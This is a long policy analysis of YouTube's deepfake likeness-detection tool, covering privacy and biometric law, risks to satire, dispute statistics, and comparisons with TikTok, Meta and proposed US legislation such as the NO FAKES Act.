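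Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million YouTube subscribers, used the tool to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week. He had first come across a fake of himself on TikTok, in a video selling a "miracle" supplement. Somebody with his audience already faces danger from fakes, while the misuse of his selfie is only a possibility.

### The wording before and after

YouTube seems to have changed little of substance in its help article after the dispute. Tecnobits' *YouTube Likeness Detection* (2025) summarised the terms on November 2, about a month before CNBC's report. It already listed the three-year limit and deletion on withdrawal, and stated that enrolling did not give YouTube permission to train generative models on a person's content. It didn't mention the optional consent for detection models, which YouTube may have added later or Tecnobits may have left out.

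By April 30, 2026, YouTube was promising in its help article that the setup data "isn't used to train Google's generative AI models without your consent", and the wording was the same on June 24. But YouTube had told CNBC that it might clarify the wording inside the product, so it may have rewritten the enrolment form without changing the help article.

The most important question is what YouTube means by "without your consent." Requiring a separate and explicit agreement would answer most of the critics' complaint, but the promise would protect users very little if accepting Google's general privacy policy were enough. YouTube more likely means a separate agreement, because the only additional use it mentions in the article is improving detection models, and it says users must "expressly" agree to that.

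Press summaries have sometimes overstated YouTube's promise. Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* reported the company's position that it does not use the data to train its algorithms. But people who tick the optional box allow YouTube to use their templates to develop its detection software.

### People who never enrolled

YouTube scans the faces of people who have not agreed to it, such as a child in the background of a stranger's birthday video. The company discloses this but says it cannot use the scans to identify anyone who has not enrolled, and it denies performing facial recognition on everyone in YouTube videos.

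That answer is correct if facial recognition means working out who somebody is. Suppose a million people have enrolled. The software compares the child's face with their templates, finds no match and discards the data, and nobody at YouTube learns the child's name.

The answer is misleading if facial recognition means measuring a face and comparing it with a database. With the standard technique, software must turn the child's face into numbers and make that comparison before it can tell that the child isn't enrolled. YouTube therefore very probably performs most of the steps of facial recognition on everyone, though it identifies only enrolled people.

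Another reason YouTube can't identify the child is that the child's template isn't in the database. If somebody added it, the same software could look for the child in every new upload. The age limit and identity check prevent this, but YouTube could change both. A government might also press the company to search for a suspect or a dissident. If YouTube really does discard the data, it would at least have to scan old videos again to find where that person had appeared.

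YouTube promises to discard data for faces that do not match an enrolled user's. But when the software mistakes someone for an enrolled user, that person's face counts as a match, and the video goes on the enrolled user's review list. YouTube also says that it does not store data on people who appear in the videos it scans, which should cover anyone misidentified this way, although the company must at least record which video produced the match.

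Outsiders cannot verify any of these deletions. Okumoko points out that YouTube has paid a $170 million penalty to the US Federal Trade Commission over its collection of children's data. That case was not about face scans, but it gives parents a reason to want evidence beyond the company's assurances.

### Consent and legitimate interests in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for handling personal data. YouTube relies on consent for people who enroll and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else it scans. The second basis lets a company handle someone's data without consent if it has a good reason that the person's rights do not outweigh. The regulation calls for particular care with children.

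YouTube has a reasonable case on that test because it is trying to protect people from impersonation, the scan is brief, and the company says it keeps nothing. But people in the background of a video can hardly object to the scan if they don't know the video exists.

The harder problem is the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely. The company can't rely on legitimate interests alone to process such data. Explicit consent would be enough, but the child at the birthday party has not given it. YouTube's claim that it does not perform facial recognition on people like the child is therefore also its best legal defense.

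The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, discusses a similar case in its guidelines on video devices, in which a hotel uses cameras to recognise VIP guests who have agreed to this. The board concluded that the system would be unlawful unless all the other guests it scanned had also consented. By that reasoning, YouTube would need consent from everyone in every new video, which it could never get. The guidelines do not bind courts, and YouTube could argue that watching hotel guests in person is more intrusive than briefly scanning a video someone has chosen to upload. Still, the similarity makes YouTube's position in Europe uncertain.

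YouTube does not explain in its help article why it has left some countries out. Privacy law may be the reason, though European law is unlikely to have kept the tool out of the whole EU, since France Télévisions has agreed to adopt it. YouTube could also have other reasons, such as difficulty checking some countries' identity documents.

### The Illinois statute

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets individuals sue companies that violate it. Before collecting a face scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. YouTube's three-year limit closely resembles this rule. Enrolled people have agreed to the scan, so YouTube's position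 is fairly strong if its form gave them the required details.

The closest precedent for everyone else is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals ruling by the Ninth Circuit on a Facebook feature that suggested names for people in photographs. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook turned each face into a string of numbers, compared it with the templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, and deleted the numbers immediately afterward.

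A lower court had ruled against Zellmer because Facebook could not possibly get consent from every stranger in a photograph. The appeals court rejected that reasoning, since the Illinois law protects any "person", not just customers. But it still ruled for Facebook because it held that the law covers only data that can identify someone, and it found no evidence that Facebook could identify non-users from the numbers.

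YouTube's search works in much the same way, so the ruling helps the company but does not guarantee that it would win. The judges relied on a Facebook product manager's statement that nobody could reverse-engineer the numbers, and Zellmer had too little evidence to dispute it. Someone suing YouTube might bring better evidence about its software. The judges also left open whether a company "collects" a face scan if it deletes the scan almost immediately.

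Law professor Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, criticised the court for treating the numbers in isolation, pointing out that Facebook could combine them with information such as a caption to work out who was in a picture. YouTube could do the same with a person's name in a video's title. Goldman also noted that courts do not ordinarily see the Ninth Circuit as the leading authority on Illinois law, so other courts may not follow its decision.

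YouTube has already settled an Illinois lawsuit over Face Blur, an editing feature that finds faces in a video so the uploader can hide some of them. Nathan Colombo, an Illinois user, alleged that YouTube stored the face scans permanently without proper consent. The company argued that the scans did not identify anyone and that it could not get consent from everyone who appears on the site. Judge James Donato allowed the case to continue in June 2023, according to FindLaw's *Colombo v. YouTube*. He held that the Illinois statute covered scans of face geometry because it lists them by name, a reading the Ninth Circuit rejected a year later.

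YouTube and Google denied the allegations and described Face Blur as a privacy feature (Levine, *YouTube Illinois Face Blur Privacy Class Action BIPA Settlement*, 2025), but they agreed to pay $6,022,500 (Mealey's, *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action*, 2026). Donato approved the settlement on January 8, 2026, and Top Class Actions (2026) expected each claimant to receive about $900. The settlement covered people who had uploaded videos, and Colombo had alleged long-term storage, so it is of little help in assessing the position of bystanders whose data YouTube discards at once.

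Illinois has also reduced the damages a company can owe in such a case. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Illinois BIPA reform reduces potential liability for collecting or sharing biometric data* (2024), a company now commits only one violation if it repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method. The statute sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation, so someone whose face YouTube scanned in 300 videos could recover $1,000 instead of $300,000. A successful case on behalf of a million residents could still cost the company $1 billion.

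### What would settle the dispute

YouTube could end most of the argument about training by stating in the enrolment form that the limits in the help article override Google's general privacy policy, and that any new use of the data requires separate consent. If the company already works this way, as it says, the change would restrict it only if it later wanted to use the data for something else.

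An outside audit could test the promises that users have to take on trust. Auditors could upload videos of volunteers who have not enrolled and look for traces of their faces in YouTube's systems. They could also enrol test users, turn off the tool and time the deletion, and check whether any templates were in the training data for Google's generators. They would have to repeat these checks because YouTube could later change its systems. An audit could show what YouTube does with a bystander's face, but a regulator or court would still have to decide whether YouTube needs that person's consent.

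Keeping each template on its owner's phone works well for unlocking the phone but poorly for YouTube's search, because the faces to be compared are on YouTube's servers. If people uploaded 20 million videos a day with one face in each, and YouTube described each face with 500 one-byte numbers, every enrolled person's phone would have to download about 10 gigabytes of face data a day. That would include data on millions of strangers, which a stalker could use to search for a victim.

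As a smaller change, YouTube could delete the selfie video once it has made the template. Reviewers would lose the still they use to recognise a complainant, and YouTube might have to ask for a new video whenever it replaced its neural network. But a thief who broke into the database would find names and lists of numbers, without the recordings that could help them pass a bank's identity check.

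## The objection that satire and reporting will be blocked

A politician who enrols in likeness detection gets a running list of new videos that show their face. Some will be scams, but others may be sketches, attack ads or news reports, and the politician's staff can ask YouTube to remove any of them without searching for them. Critics fear that powerful people will use such systems against those who mock or investigate them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, has made this argument about legislation, warning that a property right in "replicas" of people would "stymie satire and other lawful speech". The same reasoning applies to YouTube's tool, since a satirist loses the audience whether a law or a company policy led to the video's removal.

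The tool could increase wrongful removals even if YouTube's reviewers make mistakes at the same rate as before. Suppose a celebrity wants every AI comedy sketch of herself removed, and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of requests to remove lawful sketches. If her assistant finds 20 lawful sketches by hand and reports them all, YouTube will wrongly remove about one. If the tool finds 300 and the assistant reports them all, YouTube will wrongly remove about 15.

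Much satire, such as an impressionist performing in a wig, is at little risk because likeness removals cover only realistic content altered or made with AI. The people most at risk are satirists who use realistic AI fakes, reporters who show such fakes, and reporters whose real footage someone calls fake.

### What YouTube promised in March 2026

When YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, it also tried to reassure their critics, writing that it preserves parody and satire "even when used to critique world leaders or influential figures". According to Sato, Leslie Miller, YouTube's vice president of government affairs, told reporters that a video of a world leader that is "clear parody" is "likely to stay up".

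Miller's promise covers satire that is obviously fake, such as a video of a president riding a dinosaur. Deadpan sketches are harder to protect because they work by sounding almost like their targets. YouTube treats realism as a reason for removal, so a satirist who makes an imitation more convincing may make the video easier to remove.

YouTube would not say who was in the pilot, even when reporters asked about President Trump, according to Axios. It may have had a good reason, since forgers could use a membership list to find politicians who had no protection. But the public has an interest in knowing when a head of government asks a company to take down criticism. YouTube could respect both concerns by publishing how many requests officials make as a group and how many it grants.

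The list of members matters less since YouTube opened the tool in May and let other officials enrol. If YouTube names the people who file likeness claims, as it announced in August, a satirist could tell her audience that a senator had tried to block her video. That might embarrass the senator more than the video did.

Journalists can enrol to find fakes of themselves, but their own reports may also appear in a politician's list of matches. A fact-checker who plays twenty seconds of a fake to debunk it has uploaded realistic synthetic footage of a real person. YouTube's allowance for public interest should protect the report if the reviewer watches far enough to reach the debunking.

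Genuine footage is a harder problem when the person in it says it is fake. If a news site posts a hidden-camera recording of a minister taking money, the minister could complain that it was made with AI. YouTube may suspend people who file false claims, but first it has to establish that the recording is real. The news site could prove this by sharing the original file, unless that would expose its source. The reviewer could not safely rely on AI-detection software either, because it has done badly in independent tests.

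YouTube's future plans include "potentially blocking violating uploads before they go live," according to the developer news site daily.dev's summary of TechCrunch's report on the pilot. Blocking videos before anyone complains would work well for exact copies of a scam that YouTube had already removed, but poorly for new political videos, because even human reviewers can disagree about what counts as satire, and viewers could not object to the loss of a sketch they had never seen.

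### Safeguards without published results

On paper, YouTube's safeguards are reasonable. YouTube considers parody both when it reviews a request and when an uploader disputes a likeness claim. YouTube says that someone who files a request in anger can retract it through a link in the confirmation email.

The penalty for false claims does little to prevent the complaints that satirists worry about. A senator who hates a sketch can truthfully say that it is synthetic and that she thinks it violates her privacy. She loses almost nothing if YouTube disagrees, so she has little reason not to complain.

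It is not known how well the safeguards work. PPC Land noted in August that YouTube had not disclosed whether people review every dispute, how long a review takes or what share of disputes succeed. YouTube does not appear to have published any figures on likeness disputes since.

The best evidence in YouTube's favour is that creators request few removals, which limits how many can be wrongful. But politicians may be less willing to leave videos up, as Sato pointed out, and a candidate has nothing to gain from a sketch that loses her votes.

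### Content ID's dispute record

The most similar system with a published record is Content ID. It made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of their appeals.

Neither the low dispute rate, which YouTube's defenders can cite, nor the high success rate of disputes, which its critics can cite, shows how many claims were wrong. Uploaders got about 8.7 million claims lifted that year, but the published totals would be the same whether 10 million or 125 million claims were wrong. If 10 million were wrong, uploaders successfully disputed 87% of them, and the system corrects most of its mistakes. If 125 million were wrong, uploaders successfully disputed only 7% and either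 put up with the rest or failed to overturn them.

Uploaders have several reasons to put up with a wrong claim. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a baseless dispute can lead to a copyright strike, which may put off someone with a good but uncertain fair-use argument. EFF wrote in 2021, in response to YouTube's first copyright report, that users had neither the time nor the money to lobby for improvements and could not leave, because YouTube was "the only game in town". Many also have little to lose. Rights holders chose to earn money from more than 90% of claims in 2025, which usually leaves the video up, so an uploader who never expected income may not bother to object.

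Some direct evidence suggests that wrong claims are common. In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested Content ID by uploading music whose copyright status they could check. The software was generally accurate at recognising the music, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because information about who owned the rights was incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube does not require rights holders to say when a copyright expires, so a claim can remain in place after the copyright has ended. The paper is a preliminary draft whose figures may change, and because the researchers chose the music, their result does not mean that half of all claims are wrong.

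Likeness claims could go wrong in the same way, with a correct match and a wrong decision. A match largely settles a claim about a copied recording, but a claim about a comedy sketch of a senator depends on the video's purpose, since everyone agrees that the face is the senator's.

The 67% success rate is also a poor guide to how often satirists would win. Uploaders win most copyright disputes because the claimant drops the claim or does not respond in time, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. The claimant has 30 days to respond, and Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* called it "dubious" to count such a wait as a win for the uploader. YouTube itself decides privacy complaints, so a satirist probably can't win just because the senator stays silent.

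An uploader can also keep disputing a Content ID claim. If neither side gives way, YouTube restores the video and the rights holder has to go to court. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached that point, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit. YouTube describes no such process for likeness claims, so a satirist has no comparable way to make the senator sue or give up.

YouTube's public copyright form may be a better comparison than Content ID, because likeness claims also seem to start with a person's complaint, and a very large number of people can file them.

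| In 2025 | Content ID | Public copyright form |
|---|---|---|
| Who used it | 4,454 approved rights holders | 295,531 rights holders |
| Usual result | The video stays up and the rights holder earns money | YouTube removes the video |
| Share that uploaders contested | 0.51% | 9.9% |

Uploaders contested removals requested through the form about 19 times as often as Content ID claims. One likely reason is that a removal takes the video down and can bring a strike. But the form also attracts more abuse. YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of the requests were probably false claims of ownership, and the company put the rate of attempted abuse at over ten times that of its other copyright tools.

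Human involvement seems to lead to more disputes within Content ID too. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of rights holders' manual claims that year and 0.54% of automated ones. Likeness claims can block a video and depend on a person's judgement, so uploaders will probably dispute well over 0.51% of them.

A recent copyright case shows how a false complaint can hurt a creator. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reported that a company founded the year before had claimed to own musician Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song from the 19th century. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube took the video down, put a strike on her channel and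 rejected both of her appeals. The company, Media Nov Records, dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. It explained that the video, which had 125,000 views, had not "received views".

YouTube's identity check should stop a stranger from claiming somebody else's face, which is the closest equivalent. It would not help a satirist against a weak complaint from a real senator. Shokin couldn't get anybody to look at obvious evidence, and a satirist would need a reviewer to look at something much less obvious.

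### Appeals rejected within minutes

Creators had complained about YouTube's handling of appeals a year earlier. In early November 2025, people whose channels YouTube had terminated posted evidence that it had rejected their appeals within minutes. PPC Land described cases that took two to five minutes. On November 8, YouTube's support team told a creator who had been waiting since October 1 that "appeals are manually reviewed", and others responded with screenshots of their own rejections. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that many replies to creators looked more like system messages than the result of a review.

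YouTube gave a longer answer on November 13, which PPC Land (2025) summarised. Staff had looked at hundreds of social media posts and the channels behind them, upheld the vast majority of the terminations and overturned a handful. The company said it had found no bugs and that it combines automation with human review of nuanced cases. It considers only one appeal per terminated channel and answers further appeals with an automated email.

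That last rule could explain some of the instant rejections, because a creator who appealed a second time would get a reply without a new review. YouTube's standard email templates could also make a human decision look automatic. Neither explains a first appeal rejected within two minutes, since a person could hardly examine a whole channel in that time.

YouTube was also reviewing its own decisions, some of which had been wrong. PPC Land reported that on December 10 YouTube reinstated a creator called SplashPlate after the case drew wide attention, acknowledging that the channel was "not in violation" of its terms. Search Engine Journal described the case of Chase Car, who runs a news channel about electric vehicles. By the creator's account, an automated system stopped the channel from earning money, a human reviewer cleared it, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later.

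These complaints were about whole channels, and many of the terminations were for spam, so they don't show how YouTube handles likeness disputes, which may go to different reviewers. But quick decisions would be an even bigger problem for satire than for spam. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a four-minute sketch may miss the punchline, while software can spot a channel that uploads the same clip a thousand times.

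### A fake speech five days before an election

Suppose a candidate for governor has voted to close two rural hospitals. On the Thursday before a Tuesday election, a satirist posts an AI video of her at a lectern, announcing that patients may now "be ill by appointment in the next county". The face and voice are convincing. The video has an AI label, and its title calls it satire. The candidate is enrolled in the detection tool, and her staff file a removal request on Friday morning.

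The video should probably stay up under YouTube's privacy criteria, because it is a labelled joke about a public issue and shows none of the listed sensitive behaviour. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the hospital vote could mistake it for a smear.

The candidate could also cite YouTube's separate *Impersonation policy*, which says that disclosing the use of AI is "not a free pass" and bans using a cloned voice and false metadata to pass off a fake speech as real. The satirist's honest title should keep her within that rule. She would have a much weaker case if she called the video "Governor candidate's full hospital speech" and relied on the label alone. She should also avoid naming her channel after the candidate, because YouTube may remove an entire channel set up to impersonate someone.

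Real campaigns have produced fakes that are harder to defend as jokes. Techlicious described a 2025 video that appeared to show Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown, in words he never said. In March 2026, within days of YouTube announcing the pilot, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an ad with a lifelike fake of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, according to Intelligibberish's *YouTube Opens Deepfake Detection Tool to Politicians and Journalists* (2026). If YouTube gave every political fake the benefit of the doubt, opponents could defend deceptive videos as satire, but removing every convincing fake would also remove the hospital sketch.

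The election also makes it important whether YouTube reviews the video before or after blocking it. If YouTube gives the satirist 48 hours to respond, as it did in 2024, it will not begin its review until Sunday, and much of the audience may already have watched by then. If YouTube instead blocks the video on Friday and takes five days to decide the dispute in her favor, she gets the video back on Wednesday, the day after the vote, when it can no longer affect the election.

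Leaving the video up is risky for the candidate, because some voters will miss both the label and the joke, and she has only a few days to correct them. But she can reply in public, probably to a larger audience than the satirist has. The satirist can't make up for a blocked video as easily. When an election is close, YouTube would do better to leave a labelled political video up until a person has watched all of it, and to promise a decision within a day. It could still act immediately against a fake with no label or with a false title.

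## Whether the law should require such protection

YouTube offers likeness detection voluntarily. It could withdraw the tool, restrict it to famous people again or change its criteria for removing videos, and users would have little power to stop it. Supporters of legislation want the law to protect people's control over their own faces so that it doesn't depend on company policy alone. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued in a statement from Rep. Salazar's office that everyone should own their voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington".

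Coons's argument for a law is stronger for the eighth-grader than for Swift, who has lawyers and is old enough to enrol in YouTube's tool. The eighth-grader is too young to enrol, and if classmates post a fake on another site, that site may have weaker rules. A law could cover both of them on every site and let a court overrule a company that wrongly refused to remove a fake.

Opponents mostly accept that deepfakes do harm, but worry that platforms would remove lawful satire along with fraud to avoid paying damages. A company could lose thousands of dollars by leaving a video up and almost nothing by removing it. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, called this "a dangerous financial incentive" in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). If YouTube wrongly removes a sketch under its own rules, the comedian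 can post it elsewhere, but a national law would give other sites the same reason to remove it.

Both sides are arguing about the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), which would give people a right over realistic computer-made copies of themselves. The bill would not require any platform to search for their faces, so even if it passed, people would still have to rely on a voluntary tool like YouTube's or search for the fakes themselves.

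### Why copyright does not cover a face

Copyright protects original works that people create and record, such as songs, films and photographs. Nobody created a news presenter's face in that sense, so she has no copyright in it. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph of her, and her station probably owns the copyright in the broadcast. The station can complain about the copying if a scammer alters a clip of that broadcast, but if a generator produces an entirely new scene with her face, there may be no particular recording that anyone can claim.

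Voices have the same problem. US copyright law stops people from copying a singer's recording but lets them record an imitation of it. Bette Midler sued Ford over an advertisement that used a soundalike singer, and in 1988 a federal appeals court held that a voice is not copyrightable. The court still let her pursue a claim under California law, which protects people against some commercial uses of their identity.

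Many states have such laws, but they differ in whom they protect and against what. Donaldson, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, described them as a patchwork in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). The laws are also easier to use against the person who made a fake than against the site that hosts it, because a federal statute, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 makes an exception for intellectual property law, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes state laws on a person's identity.

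Content ID is a poor legal model for likeness detection because people shown in deepfakes have no federal right equivalent to copyright. No law required YouTube to build Content ID, but record companies and film studios could sue over infringing uploads, which gave YouTube a strong reason to cooperate. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a site from damages if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material when a copyright owner complains. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over a person's likeness and classify it as intellectual property for the purposes of Section 230, so that people shown in deepfakes could sue a site as well as an uploader.

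### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

US law already requires platforms to act quickly on sexual deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. While the act was still a bill, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* explained that it covers AI-made images as well as real ones.

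Since May 2026, sites that host users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. YouTube's 2024 privacy process gave uploaders 48 hours just to respond.

The Take It Down Act's removal rule also protects children, so it covers some of the people YouTube's tool leaves out. If a pupil posts a sexual fake of a schoolteacher, the site must remove it within two days of her complaint. The Act doesn't cover a fake that shows her stealing from the staff room, even though she could lose her job over it. The NO FAKES Act would cover that kind of fake too.

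Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act point out that it gives uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. This is less of a problem for intimate images than it would be for political videos, because sites rarely need to judge whether an intimate image is satirical or newsworthy before removing it. Extending the Act's 48-hour removal deadline to every deepfake would require sites to make many more of those judgements.

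### Labels in Europe, and the Mentana decision

The European Union has concentrated on telling viewers what is fake. Article 50 of its AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to mark the output in a form software can read. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial, unless acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. For obviously artistic or satirical works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

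The duties in Article 50 apply to Google as the maker of the video generator Veo, and to an advertising agency that publishes a deepfake. YouTube does not take on these duties merely by hosting someone else's video, and a teenager who posts a fake of a classmate for fun is probably exempt as a private user. Article 50 therefore offers little help to anyone who wants a fake taken down.

The EU began applying its transparency rules, including the requirement to label deepfakes, in August 2026, according to an AFP report in CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed giving suppliers of existing AI generators more time to add machine-readable marks, but the proposal did not delay the separate duty to tell viewers about a deepfake.

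A label can stop viewers from being fooled, but the person in the video may still be humiliated. PPC Land noted that in the Italian data protection authority's decision on deepfakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana, disclosure did not remedy the harm. A recognisable face or voice is personal data under EU law, so people may have a privacy claim even against a properly labelled fake.

### TikTok and Meta choose different people to protect

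Other platforms have built voluntary tools for different groups of people. TikTok tested one with creators in July 2026 and announced a global launch for public figures on November 20. AFP reported that politicians and accounts with large followings can use it to find and report AI-made content that uses their image without consent. TikTok is introducing the tool gradually and linked the launch to 2027 elections in countries including Italy, France and Greece, which helps explain why it is open to politicians but generally not to ordinary users such as schoolteachers.

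In October 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was testing a narrower use of face matching, to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. When its systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with a public figure's profile pictures. If the faces match and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advertisement. At first, Meta enrolled public figures itself and let them opt out, but when it extended the system to the EU and the UK in 2025, it asked public figures there to opt in.

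| Platform | Who is covered | What it looks for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Adults with access to a channel, and entertainers without one, in the countries it covers | An enrolled person's face in new videos | The person reviews the match and can request removal |
| TikTok | Politicians and accounts with large followings | AI-made content that uses their image | The person can report it |
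| Meta | Public figures | Their faces in suspected scam advertisements | Meta blocks confirmed scams |

Meta's design suits the fake Tom Hanks diabetes advertisement better than YouTube's does, because it doesn't rely on Hanks to check a list. It also puts little satire at risk, since it compares faces only in advertisements that already look fraudulent. But it does nothing about a humiliating fake that isn't an advertisement.

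YouTube's tool covers the widest group of adults. A schoolteacher with 40 followers could enrol and find a deepfake that a pupil made of her and posted on YouTube. If the pupil posted it on TikTok instead, she would probably not qualify for TikTok's tool. Supporters of a legal right can fairly argue that her protection should not depend on which app the pupil chooses.

### The right that the NO FAKES Act would create

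The bill would give every person, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The term covers works in which the person never performed or appeared, and real performances whose fundamental character someone has materially changed. As under YouTube's rules, cartoons and human impressionists would not qualify.

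The right would be a form of property, but people could not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. People could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed contract with a reasonably specific description of the planned uses. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval and could last at most five years, or until the person turned 18 if that came sooner. Union agreements that deal with digital replicas could set different terms.

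These rules help protect young actors desperate for work from permanently signing away the rights to their likeness. But a company could still use a replica it made under the licence after the licence expired, as long as it kept to the original terms.

The right would also last for ten years after death. Heirs could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed continued public use of the voice or likeness. Under an amendment adopted in committee, an old recording that is still commercially available counts as use. Elvis Presley died in 1977 and his records are still on sale, so his heirs could probably register the right and keep it until 2047.

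People could sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica of them available to the public. They could also sue over products designed mainly to copy specific people without permission. The supplier of a general video generator would not be liable simply because a customer used it to make a deepfake, so Google could continue to offer Veo.

### Notice, removal and later copies

A person who found a fake would send the platform a signed notice identifying themselves and the video. They would have to state in good faith that the replica was unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applied. To keep its protection from damages, the platform would have to remove the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", a looser deadline than the 48-hour limit for intimate images.

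After processing a notice, sites made up mainly of users' uploads, such as YouTube, would also have to make a digital fingerprint of the video and remove matching copies that people upload later. This would help against reposted scams like the Hanks advertisement.

The duty requires a fingerprint precise enough that the site is effectively certain not to confuse two different pieces of material. The simplest kind, a cryptographic hash, changes completely if a scammer trims a single second from the video, so it would miss the edited copy. Each platform could choose a more flexible method, and YouTube has years of experience with one in Content ID. The automatic duty would not cover copies already online when the platform processed the notice, so the person would have to report those separately.

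Apart from this duty to remove copies, platforms would not have to monitor their sites for replicas. That limit is sensible, because a requirement to search for everyone's face would push every video site, including small ones with poor security, to collect face templates and scan bystanders. The bill also addresses one reason a company might avoid building a tool voluntarily, since using one to remove content would not by itself prove that the company knew of a particular violation.

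### Getting a lawful video back

According to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, earlier versions of the bill drew criticism from open-internet groups because they gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal. The 2026 version adds a counter-notice modelled on the DMCA's, in which the uploader can argue that the video is not a replica, that the person authorised it or that an exception applies.

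The procedure requires much more of the uploader than of the complainant. A complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader has to sign on paper before a notary, state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, provide an address and telephone number, and agree that a US federal court can hear the case. An anonymous satirist who mocks a powerful person may reasonably decide not to go through this for one sketch.

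The bill then lets the platform choose whether to restore the video, although Donaldson wrote in summary that the platform restores it if nobody sues within 14 days. A platform that wants to restore the video safely must wait at least 14 days after receiving the counter-notice, and the bill sets no maximum.

If a platform removed the satirist's hospital sketch on the Friday before a Tuesday election, the sketch would not return under this procedure until ten days after the vote, even if she found a notary that afternoon. The platform could refuse to remove the sketch because satire is lawful, but it would risk damages if a court disagreed.

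The bill would punish false complaints more heavily than YouTube does. Anyone who knowingly misrepresented an important fact in a notice would owe $25,000 or the actual losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation. A celebrity who sent notices against 300 lawful sketches without considering whether they were satire would risk owing $7.5 million. But a satirist would have to sue to collect anything, and she would face the same $25,000 penalty for a false counter-notice.

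### How damages could affect satire

The bill's exceptions cover much of the speech that critics want to protect. They include genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, as well as fleeting or negligible uses and news reports in which the replica is relevant. Documentaries and biographical works also qualify, even if somewhat fictionalized, unless they create the false impression that the person took part. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The bill separately protects libraries, archives and non-commercial educational work.

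Labeling content as AI-generated would not be a defense under the bill, just as it is not under YouTube's rules on likeness claims. A label could still help a satirist persuade a court that she was not trying to deceive anyone.

The greater difficulty is that the platform would have to decide whether an exception applied while facing a possible claim for damages. The amount of damages depends on who broke the law.

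| Who is liable | Minimum damages for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other organisation | $25,000 per work |

A person could recover more by proving larger losses, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations. A successful plaintiff would also recover legal fees, but a successful defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. If each view counted as a transmission, a platform that had made no good-faith effort would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 views.

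Even the lower amount, $25,000, could make a cautious company remove a good joke. Suppose a sketch gets 100,000 views and earns $500 from advertising, of which YouTube keeps 45%, or $225. Leaving the sketch up loses money on average if YouTube has more than a 0.9% chance of being sued and having to pay those damages. If only one complainant in ten would sue, YouTube could tolerate a 9% chance of losing each case, though legal costs would lower that figure.

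This calculation leaves out YouTube's interest in keeping creators happy. A large company might also defend an important political video at a loss, which a small site could less easily afford. Uploaders would not contest every mistaken removal. Even in YouTube's copyright system, where they don't need a notary, they contested only about a tenth of the removals requested through the public form in 2025.

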